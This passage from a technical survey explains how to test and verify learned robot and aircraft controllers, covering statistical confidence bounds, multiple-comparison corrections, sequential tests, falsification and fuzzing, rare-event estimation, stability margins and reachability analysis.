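Vincent and colleagues checked the four kinds of bound on the standard simulated robots Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. For each check, they took one fixed plan of commands, calculated a bound from 100 runs, and repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs. They estimated the true value from 10,000 runs. All four kinds of bound were correct at least 80% of the time, the chosen confidence level. The bounds on the 70% quantile and the failure rate were close to the true values, while those on the mean and the worst outcomes were looser.

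These checks were fairly easy. Each plan was a fixed sequence of commands that lasted only 20 time steps and did not respond to what the robot was doing. Only the starting state was random. This doesn't weaken the mathematics, but the checks give little idea of how loose the bounds would be for a learned controller on a long task.

A further experiment used the bounds to accept or reject plans for the Ant robot after ten runs each. A plan had to keep the robot's body within a certain height range in at least 70% of runs, and the test could wrongly accept a bad plan at most 20% of the time. A plan therefore passed if it failed no more than once in ten runs. The results for 20 random plans closely matched the theory.

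A ten-run test rejects many good plans. A plan that meets the height requirement in 80% of runs is good enough, but it has only a 38% chance of passing. Even a plan that meets it in 90% of runs has only a 74% chance. The guarantee covers only the risk of accepting a bad plan, so a rejection may just mean that ten runs were too few.

### Choosing the best of several policies

Suppose a team trains ten policies, tests each in 50 separate runs and deploys one with a perfect score. If every policy has a true success rate of 94%, each has a 4.5% chance of succeeding in all 50 runs, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 37%. The team would then claim, at 95% confidence, that the deployed policy's success rate is at least 94.2%, which is false. Its chance of making this false claim is therefore 37%, although it believes the chance is at most 5%.

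The Bonferroni correction accounts for choosing among several tested policies by dividing the allowed error rate among them. With ten policies, each bound gets an error rate of 0.5%, and 50 successes in 50 runs then support a lower bound of only 89.9% on the success rate. With 95% confidence, all ten bounds hold, so the bound for the chosen policy holds too, however the team chose it.

The Bonferroni correction also works if all ten policies face the same 50 starting conditions, which makes their results dependent. If each policy has its own independent runs, Vincent and colleagues use the slightly sharper Šidák correction, which gives 90.0%.

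One experiment tested the need for a correction when choosing among plans, using a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. It compared 20 plans, with 30 runs each, and the plan with the lowest upper bound on the 70% quantile of cost was chosen. The bound was meant to hold with 80% confidence. Without the correction, the bound for the chosen plan was the seventh-highest of its 30 costs, and it held in fewer than 80% of 500 repetitions. With the correction, the bound was the fourth-highest cost, and it held in at least 80%.

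A correction can change the verdict even for a single policy if the test covers several conditions. GS and colleagues tested each policy at nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise, and wanted all nine bounds to hold together at 90% confidence. The requirement was a failure rate of at most 5%. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 runs without noise. The correction raised the upper limit on its failure rate from about 4.9% to 5.10%, so the policy failed a test it would otherwise have passed.

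GS and colleagues use the passing combinations to map a region of safe operation, but their bounds cover only the nine combinations tested, not those in between.

Choosing a policy first and then testing it on new cases often takes fewer runs. To show 95% success for the best of ten policies with the Bonferroni correction, each policy needs 104 runs without a failure, or 1,040 in total. A team could instead run each policy 50 times, pick a winner, and test it in 59 new runs. That takes 559 runs and needs no correction, because the choice did not depend on the final 59. If the winner fails that test, however, moving on to the runner-up requires a correction.

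*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses fresh scenarios for its final decision in this way. It tests several policies at that stage, so it still corrects for their number. It also runs each candidate and a reference policy on the same scenarios and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. This can make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose policy A fails in five of 100 scenarios, and policy B fails in the same five and five others. If the two were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favor A would be 1 in 32. If A and B had faced different scenarios, luck could easily explain the difference between 95 and 90 successes.

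Without such pairing, small differences take many runs to establish. *Physical AI* calculates that each policy needs about 356 independent trials to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. The survey also warns that trials on a real robot may not be independent, because they can share a setup, an operator or a long stretch of continuous operation.

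### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The run counts in the table of success rates are valid only if the engineer chooses one row in advance. Suppose an engineer wants to show 95% success but sees one failure in the planned 59 runs. The engineer then adds 34 runs to reach the 93 that allow one failure and, if there is another failure, 31 more to reach the 124 that allow two. A policy with a success rate of exactly 95% has less than a 5% chance of passing at any single stage, but a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three. Adding more stages increases this chance further.

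In a sequential test, the engineer can look at the results after every run. In a simple version for the same requirement, the engineer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and accepts the policy if the score ever reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore stop at any time, or continue for as long as the budget lasts, without raising the chance of wrongly accepting the policy above 5%.

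| Failures so far | Runs to show 95% success, size fixed in advance | Runs to show 95% success, sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The flexibility requires about 20 to 25% more runs in each row, but the test can still succeed after an early failure. The factors 0.99 and 0.01 come from a guess that the true failure rate is 1%. A poor guess makes the test slower but does not invalidate it.

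Most recent work on sequential tests in robotics compares two policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present a test for success rates that requires a maximum number of trials but can stop earlier. They applied it to recorded trials of a two-armed robot folding a towel, where one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92% of 50. Their test and two older sequential methods would all have found the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy. None of the methods reached a decision for two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. That is the right outcome for such a small difference, and a higher maximum would have let the engineers continue testing.

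A pass/fail result treats a robot that completes 90% of a task like one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore compare scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply a running total by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy. The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average, so reaching 20 is again strong evidence that it is better. In their experiments, this took up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size.

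Ranking ten policies involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and dividing the allowed error rate by 45 means each one needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the error allowance from each decided comparison to those still open, which makes them easier to decide. It also runs more trials on the policies that are hardest to tell apart. The method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than others with similar guarantees. The rules for passing on the allowance must be set before the first trial. A simulator can help to set them, and if it ranks the policies wrongly, the test takes longer but the error rate stays within the allowed limit.

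### Retesting after a fix

If a policy fails three of 59 test cases and the developers retrain it after studying the failures, success on all 59 of the same cases does not show a 95% success rate. The calculation behind the 59 runs assumes that the cases are a fresh random sample for the policy under test, but the developers used these cases to shape the new policy. In the extreme case, a policy that had memorized the right commands for the 59 cases would pass even if it failed everywhere else.

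*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and its argument applies to controllers too. It distinguishes three ways a useless change can look like an improvement. Developers may pick the luckiest of several candidates, test so often that something passes by chance, or adapt later candidates to earlier results on the same cases. A Bonferroni correction handles the first two but not the third, because it assumes that the candidates do not depend on the test cases.

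Their remedy is to tell the developers after each test only whether the change was accepted or rejected, with no scores and no list of failed cases. The test cases can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. The number of possible sequences is finite, so a correction can cover them all.

If developers retest a controller until it first passes, only one history is possible before each test. Before the fourth test, for example, there must have been three rejections. If the developers allow themselves at most ten attempts, there are at most ten policies they could ever test, and none of them depends on the details of the test cases. A Bonferroni correction for ten candidates is then enough, and a version that passes all 50 cases has a success rate of at least 89.9% at 95% confidence.

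Sun and colleagues tried their method on a language model that proposed changes to a data-classification program over 200 rounds. Under other acceptance schemes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with none under theirs. Their final programs performed about as well as the best from the other schemes. However, as the number of rounds and accepted changes grows, a real improvement must be larger to be accepted.

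Developers can hardly repair a controller without knowing which cases it fails, so they need a separate set of cases to study freely while someone else keeps the final test cases hidden. In a simulator, drawing new cases for every test is usually easier and removes the dependence on earlier results. Developers who keep retesting until a policy passes still need to correct for the number of attempts. For example, if ten policies each have a true success rate of 94% and each is tested on 50 new cases, there is a 37% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

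## How are rare and worst-case failures found?

Random test runs are enough when an operator can accept one failure in a hundred or a thousand. For aircraft, the tolerable rate can be a million times lower. If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, an engineer needs this chance to be at most 5% when λ is exactly one in a billion. That takes

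T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

or about 340,000 years, without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used similar arithmetic to argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They took the usual requirement to be a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, one test unit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would still need 114 years.

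Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, this model required removing 23 bugs, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to let three separately written programs vote. If each independently fails on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

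Voting among separately trained policies probably has the same weakness. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) found that policies trained with different algorithms for the same task tended to fail in similar regions.

Fast simulation looks like a better shortcut now than it did in 1993. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran 1,000 times faster than real time, three billion hours of simulated flight would take 300 hours. But the result would be the simulated aircraft's failure rate, which could differ from the real aircraft's because even slight errors in the simulator matter when the rate is one in a billion.

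### What aviation authorities ask

The US rule for large airplanes, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. Engineers conventionally take "extremely improbable" to mean a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an acceptable but optional way to comply.

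In practice, engineers apply the number to hardware faults and not to software. For software, they rely on development assurance, a documented process of writing, reviewing and testing code against its requirements. This process is hard to apply to a trained network because the network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write rules for machine learning. In November 2025 it published a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The framework covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will add reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the framework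 to particular fields of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements. A developer of a learned flight controller therefore has a demanding safety target but no European specification written for reinforcement learning.

### Searching with a score

An engineer who can't wait for a rare failure can look for one. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failure disproves the claim that the controller always meets its requirement. A typical search has four steps:

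1. Turn the requirement into a robustness score, which is positive when the controller meets the requirement with room to spare and negative when it fails.
2. Run the policy under some sequence of disturbances and calculate the score.
3. Let an optimizer change the sequence to lower the score.
4. Repeat until the score falls below zero or the budget runs out, and keep the sequence with the lowest score.

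The toy plant with the weaker rule u = −0.5x shows why the score matters. At the nominal gain, the error follows x′ = 0.7x + d, where each push d is +0.1 or −0.1. The error starts at zero, a run lasts ten steps, and there is a wall at 0.32. The score is 0.32 minus the largest error in the run. Ten positive pushes bring the error to 0.324, for a score of −0.004. If any push is negative, the error stays below 0.32, so only one of the 1,024 possible sequences fails.

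Random testing needs 1,024 runs on average to find that sequence. A simple optimizer can start from any sequence, reverse one push at a time and keep each change that lowers the score. It always finds the failure within about 100 runs, because every sequence except the failing one has at least one reversal that brings the error closer to the wall. If the score were only "pass" or "fail", no single reversal would change it until nine of the ten pushes were right.

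A search for low training returns can miss unsafe runs. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, gives the example of a car that ignores a stop sign, arrives sooner and earns a higher reward. Zolfagharian's method, STARLA, searches for unsafe states instead. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which recombines parts of earlier runs, and a learned model that predicts which runs are likely to be unsafe.

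### Adversaries that learn

A fixed sequence of disturbances may stop causing failures after a small change to the controller. In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) therefore train a second policy, the adversary, to cause failures. It can control another car, a pedestrian or a traffic light, and it reacts to what the tested vehicle does. They prove that, under certain conditions, an adversary that has caused one failure will also cause failures from nearby starting positions and in slightly modified vehicles. Developers could reuse the adversary as a quick check after each software change.

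The adversary needs rules, because without them causing a failure is trivial. Qin and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. If that car may drive backward on a highway, no controller can be safe. They rank the rules by priority and reward the adversary for making the vehicle under test fail only if the adversary has obeyed every rule. Otherwise its reward depends on the most important rule it broke, so it can't gain by breaking an important rule to satisfy minor ones.

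Adaptive stress testing uses probabilities instead of fixed rules. It searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). An adversary chooses a disturbance at each step, and the simulator shows whether a failure has occurred. A common reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. Lee and colleagues used the method to find the most likely trajectories that ended in a midair collision when testing a prototype collision-avoidance system.

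In the toy plant, suppose the pushes now follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently at each step. Ten equal pushes of 0.099 just reach the wall. A series that builds up to final pushes of 0.056, 0.080, 0.114 and 0.163 also just reaches it, and is the most likely way to get there. This series is almost 9,000 times as likely as the ten equal pushes, because the loop has mostly corrected the early pushes by the time the error reaches the wall. A worst-case search would ignore likelihood and use the largest pushes that the uncertainty set allows.

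### Do guided searches beat random testing?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a common way to test ordinary software. A fuzzer starts from a stock of test cases, alters them slightly, and keeps the altered cases that look promising. For a policy, a test case is usually a starting state or a layout of the surroundings. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five such methods and random testing 12 hours each on three simulated tasks: a weak car that must rock its way up a hill (MountainCar), a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker), and driving in the city simulator CARLA. The numbers of distinct crashes, averaged over five repetitions, were:

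| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing won 10 of the 15 comparisons. Only MDPFuzz, which favors starting cases that led to low rewards, beat it on every task, by 2% on MountainCar and 49% on BipedalWalker. Its 85% lead on CARLA is less certain, because the standard deviation of its count there was more than half the mean.

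Random testing ran more tests than MDPFuzz on all three tasks, but MDPFuzz found more crashes because a larger share of its tests failed (3.3% compared with 1.8% on BipedalWalker). Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed, which may explain its lead over the slower fuzzers but not its lead over random testing.

The crash counts also overstate how much an engineer learns, because two crashes count as distinct if they differ in either the starting case or the path. Thousands of them may come from one weakness. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by behavior, those from MDPFuzz fell into 2 groups and those from random testing into about 6. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) reports the same pattern. Fuzzers found more faults than random testing on every task except a simulated moon landing, but their faults were concentrated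 in particular clusters, while random testing found a wider variety. In CARLA, a simplified fuzzer found 33% more faults than MDPFuzz.

The policies in the 2026 comparison failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests, so their failures were hardly rare. Lin and colleagues chose better policies, which failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests, and counted the tests each method needed to find the first failure. The averages over 20 repetitions were:

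| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | at least 96,192 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, spreads the tests evenly over the range of conditions but begins with those a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting fast. It needs no score, and it beat random testing on every task.

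MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and CureFuzz rely mainly on the reward for guidance, which helps only on some tasks. On Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so these three had as little guidance as the optimizer with a pass/fail score, and MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. On Mountain Car, low-reward successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. However, MDPFuzz was also given 2,000 successful runs to start from, and when these are counted, it has hardly any advantage over random testing.

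Even the rarest of these failures occurred about once in 1,800 runs. Finding failures this frequent is weak evidence that a method would find one that occurs once in a billion runs.

Other searches look for the boundary between success and failure. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes one for a learned driving controller. When the controller passes at one setting and fails at another, the method tests settings in between until it finds a pass next to a failure. Along a line of 65 settings, this takes six tests once both ends have been tested. But if the controller passes at both ends, the search can miss failures between them. The study therefore also ran a complete grid of 1,152 trials to check the search's results.

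### What a failure proves, and what a failed search proves

One reproducible failure shows that the policy does not work throughout the uncertainty set, but it does not show how often the policy fails. In CARLA, about 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of random tests, because the fuzzer selects difficult cases.

Some tests are impossible for any controller, so failing them does not reveal a flaw in the policy. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy completed the same test. This excludes impossible tests, but also solvable ones that both policies failed. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs no second policy. If a car gets through a course with five obstacles but crashes after a tester removes one of them, the crash was avoidable, because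 the route that worked before was still open.

A search that finds no failures proves much less than the same number of successful random tests. On Mountain Car, G-Model found no failure in 19 of its 20 attempts, each with 100,000 tests, although 100,000 random tests of the same policy found 56 failures. If 100,000 independent random runs all succeed, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.003%. The same number of successes from a search gives no such limit, because the search did not draw its cases from the test distribution. A search that finds nothing is still some evidence of reliability if the same method has found failures planted in similar controllers, but that evidence is hard to quantify.

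An adversary may also make the controller fail with a disturbance that could never occur, such as a gust that reverses at full strength 50 times a second. If the uncertainty set allows that gust, the failure refutes a worst-case claim about the set. But it is weak evidence about how the aircraft would perform in flight, and a designer who retrains the policy to withstand the gust may reduce performance with no practical benefit.

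Supporters of adaptive stress testing can reply that limits on likelihood solve this problem. The method penalizes the adversary for every improbable gust, so the adversary will use an absurd sequence only if nothing more plausible causes a failure. The engineer can also discard any failure whose probability is below some threshold. The method therefore ranks failures by how much they matter in practice, which a search over a set of disturbances without probabilities can't do.

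This reply holds as long as the probabilities are right. In the toy plant, ten pushes of 0.099 in a row are each about two standard deviations from zero. If the pushes are independent, the chance of ten in a row at least that large is roughly 1 in 10¹⁶, and any sensible threshold would exclude them. But a steady wind routinely produces ten similar pushes in a row, so a model that treats gusts as independent would give an ordinary windy day a probability near zero. Engineers therefore need either a disturbance model that includes how long gusts last or a separate search with constant disturbances.

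### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Importance sampling can turn a biased search into an estimate of the failure rate. The engineer draws disturbances from a proposal distribution that makes failures common, then gives each failed run a weight:

weight = probability of the run under the test distribution / its probability under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, including the successful ones.

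Take the toy plant with pushes of ±0.1 and the wall at 0.32. With a fair coin for each push, the failure rate is 1 in 1,024, or 0.098%, and 100 runs have a 91% chance of showing no failure at all. Suppose that the engineer instead uses a coin that gives a positive push 90% of the time. Ten positive pushes then have a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each failed run gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.0028, so 35 failures in 100 runs give an estimate of

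35 × 0.0028 / 100 = 0.00098

which is almost exactly right. The typical error of such an estimate is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 55,000 runs to do as well.

If a second wall is added at −0.32, ten negative pushes also cause a failure, and the true rate doubles to 1 in 512. The biased coin produces ten negative pushes only once in 10 billion runs, so the engineer will almost certainly still get an estimate near 0.098%, with the same apparent error of 14%. Nothing in the data will show that half of the failures are missing. If the rare run did occur, its weight would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, and the estimated failure rate would be far above 100%. The method is correct on average over endless repetitions, but a single estimate can be badly wrong.

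A partial remedy is to use the fair coin for a random tenth of the runs and calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10. In 10,000 runs, about 1,000 would use the fair coin, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of those would hit the second wall. This protects against missed failures only if they are common enough to appear in the fair-coin runs.

Learned models can cause similar problems. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) chooses the next tests using a surrogate, a fast model that predicts where a policy will fail. When data are scarce, it corrects the surrogate's predictions with importance weights. According to the paper, performance still depends on the surrogate's initial quality.

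Splitting leaves the disturbances as they are and breaks the path to failure into easier stages. In the example with one wall, the engineer might use two:

1. Run 320 simulations for five steps. An error above 0.25 requires five positive pushes, so about 10 runs, or 1 in 32, get that far.
2. Copy the saved states of those runs to start 320 new simulations, with fresh pushes for the last five steps. About 10 of them hit the wall.

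The estimate is 10/320 × 10/320, or 1 in 1,024. This takes the work of 320 full runs, while ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 for the same precision. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. In the ideal case, nine stages of 1,000 runs, with one run in ten passing each stage, could estimate a rate of one in a billion with a typical error of about 30%.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restart a run, and disturbances that keep varying after the restart. If only the starting state is random, all copies of a run end the same way, and the engineer needs a variant that makes small changes to the starting states instead. Runs that fail must also pass through the stages first. A policy that flies perfectly until it reaches one altitude at which its network outputs a badly wrong command may never show the growing error used to define the stages.

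Both methods can make the three billion hours unnecessary in a simulator, but they cannot correct a wrong test distribution. Suppose a controller fails only in gusts more than six standard deviations above average. If gusts follow a bell curve, that happens about once in a billion gusts. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineer assumed, the failure rate is about 25 times as high.

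## When can performance bounds be proved mathematically?

Unlike a sampled test, a proof can bound performance without a test distribution, but it usually requires equations for the plant as well as the network's weights. The oldest proofs of this kind apply to linear loops and show only how far the plant can change before the loop becomes unstable and the error grows without limit.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

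The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. Gain and lag often change together, so *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) also uses the disk margin m. The loop stays stable if the gain changes by any factor between 1/m and m, or if a smaller gain change is combined with a limited lag. A disk margin of 1 means the loop has no tolerance for changes in gain or lag.

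| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy plant, u = −1.2x | 0.17 to 1.83 | 49° | 1.83 |
| Toy plant, u = −0.5x | 0.40 to 4.40 | 55° | 2.50 |
| Doyle's plant, optimal controller | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° | 1.0007 |
| Doyle's plant, learned policy | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° | 1.009 |

The phase margins explain why one step of delay destabilized the first toy controller but not the second. For u = −1.2x, one step of delay adds 65° of lag at the frequency where the phase margin is measured, which exceeds the 49° margin. For the weaker controller, that frequency is lower and one step adds only 24°, so the controller tolerates two steps of delay but not three.

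Doyle's plant, from a 1978 paper by the control theorist John Doyle, has two states and is unstable without control. Its sensor gives a noisy reading of only one state. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, theory gives the controller that minimizes average cost. On Doyle's plant, the loop with this controller becomes unstable if the actuator is just 0.07% stronger than the model assumes.

Venkataraman and Seiler then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy with four adjustable parameters, improving it in small steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from rollouts. The best policy's cost was 8.3% higher than the optimal controller's, and its margin was almost as small. The margins are small mainly because the controller can't observe both states. If it could, the optimal controller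 would have provably good margins.

The proposed remedy is to vary the actuator's gain during training by multiplying the commands by a random factor around 1, with a range set between ±10% and ±40%. Wider ranges increased both the disk margin and the cost, so the designer can trade one for the other. Stronger random disturbances from outside the loop reduced the margins, so adding them in training is no substitute for varying the gain.

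In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, 25 searches found policies with costs about 4% to 18% above the optimum. Their disk margins ranged from 1.013, which is almost no margin, to a more useful 1.31. A developer who compared only the returns could easily have picked a fragile policy.

### Several uncertain parameters at once

These margins describe changes at a single point in the loop. The structured singular value covers several parameters that change together. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest combined change that destabilizes the loop.

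In the toy plant, let the growth factor be 1.2(1 + δ₁) and the actuator gain 1 + δ₂. With the controller u = −1.2x, each step multiplies the error by

λ = 1.2(δ₁ − δ₂)

The loop becomes unstable when λ reaches 1 or −1. Changes of 41.7% each in opposite directions are enough, so the structured singular value is 1/0.417 = 2.4. "Structured" means the calculation takes the form of the uncertainty into account. If a physical link forced δ₁ and δ₂ to be equal, they would cancel, and no change of any size would destabilize the loop.

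A neural policy is nonlinear, so engineers usually begin by replacing the plant and the policy with linear approximations around the equilibrium, the state in which the system comes to rest. *Improved Robustness Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Embedded Control Systems* (Kim, 2022) shows that these approximations can be badly wrong for a policy that balances a pendulum. The pendulum comes to rest where the policy's torque balances gravity, which may not be exactly upright. If the pendulum's mass or length changes, the resting position shifts, and the policy may respond quite differently there.

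The usual method ignores this shift. It found the loop stable for every mass from 0.7 to 3 kg and every length from 0.75 to 1.25 m, although a significant part of that region is unstable. Kim's method estimates the shift. For a pendulum of 2 kg and 1 m, it puts the smallest destabilizing change at about 1.7 (in kilograms or meters, whichever change is larger). This is better than finding no limit, but it is far above the true value of about 0.2, and shortening the pendulum by 1.7 m would give it a negative length.

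Kim attributes the remaining gap to abrupt changes in the policy's command, which shift the resting position a long way. Both estimates err on the unsafe side, so a margin from a linearized policy is optimistic for the real loop, even when the calculation for the linear model is exact. For a small system, an engineer can find the actual resting position for each mass and length and linearize again there, which is how Kim found the true boundary.

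### Dynamics missing from the model

A margin also gives some protection against dynamics that the designer left out. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of speed that comes with this protection in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two learning methods on a motor that turns a shaft to a target angle. The controller receives the angle and the speed, but the motor's torque lags slightly behind the command, and neither method accounted for this lag. The model-free method learned the long-term cost of each command directly from data. The model-based method used data to fit a linear model of the motor, then calculated the best controller for that model.

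To compare the methods fairly, Svedlund and colleagues made each controller gentler until the loop met the same stability requirements. They then measured the rise time, which is how long the shaft takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final angle. Times are in units of the motor's main time constant:

| Neglected lag | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
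| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

A lag of 1% of the main time constant made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower. Filtering the measurements and commands reduces this sensitivity, but the model-free method remains the less robust of the two. Both controllers are simple linear rules for one motor, so the figures don't apply directly to neural networks. The stability requirements used the complete model, including the lag. If the analysis had also left out the lag, the fast controllers would have passed.

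### Following a set through the network

Reachability analysis deals with the nonlinear policy directly. It starts from the set of all possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every command the network could output, and then calculates a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats these steps until the end of the task. If none of these reachable sets of states touches the unsafe region, no run can enter that region.

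Each set is usually larger than necessary. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding the exact output set of a network with ReLU units is NP-hard, so exact methods can become too slow to use as networks grow. Tools therefore calculate a simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one.

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to do by hand. Take the toy plant with gain b = 1 and an actuator that cannot exceed ±1.2:

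h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

u = 1.2 − 1.2h₁ + 1.2h₂

For errors between −1 and 1, this network is the familiar rule u = −1.2x. Larger errors get the full command of ±1.2. Suppose that x can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. x + 1 lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and so does h₁.
2. x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
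3. u lies between 1.2 − 1.2 × 2.5 = −1.8 and 1.2 − 1.2 × 1.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.
4. The next error, 1.2x + u, lies between 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 and 1.8 + 0 = 1.8.

The true range of the next error is only 0 to 0.6. Step 3 combines the highest h₁, which requires x = 1.5, with the lowest h₂, which requires x to be at most 1. Step 4 also combines values that cannot occur together, the smallest error and the strongest command. A second round of interval arithmetic gives a range of −3.6 to 4.3, although the true error is by then zero.

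Splitting the starting range helps. If the engineer treats 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5 separately, the first step gives −0.6 to 1.2. A better remedy is to keep track of where each uncertainty came from. Write x = 1 + 0.5p, where p is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then h₁ is exactly 2 + 0.5p. The second unit has a kink in this range, so a sloping line plus a second unknown q, also between −1 and 1, takes its place:

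h₂ = 0.125 + 0.25p + 0.125q

The command is now −1.05 − 0.3p + 0.15q, and the next error is

0.15 + 0.3p + 0.15q

which lies between −0.3 and 0.6. In the second step, every possible error is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is zero and u is exactly −1.2x. All the unknowns cancel, and the proof gives an error of exactly zero. A set in this form, a center plus fixed multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, is a zonotope.

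The same calculation can include other uncertainties. An actuator tolerance of ±0.1 adds another unknown to each command. From the second step on, the error stays within ±0.1. A sensor error widens the set of inputs to the network but not the set of true states that enters the plant.

Reachable sets can also bound performance. In the example without actuator error, the sum of squared errors is at most 1.5² + 0.6² = 2.61. The run starting at x = 1.5 reaches this value, so the bound is exact. For rewards that penalize the distance from a target, Wendl and colleagues similarly add up the worst distance at each step. Such a sum is often larger than the total for any single run, because the worst states at different steps may come from different runs.

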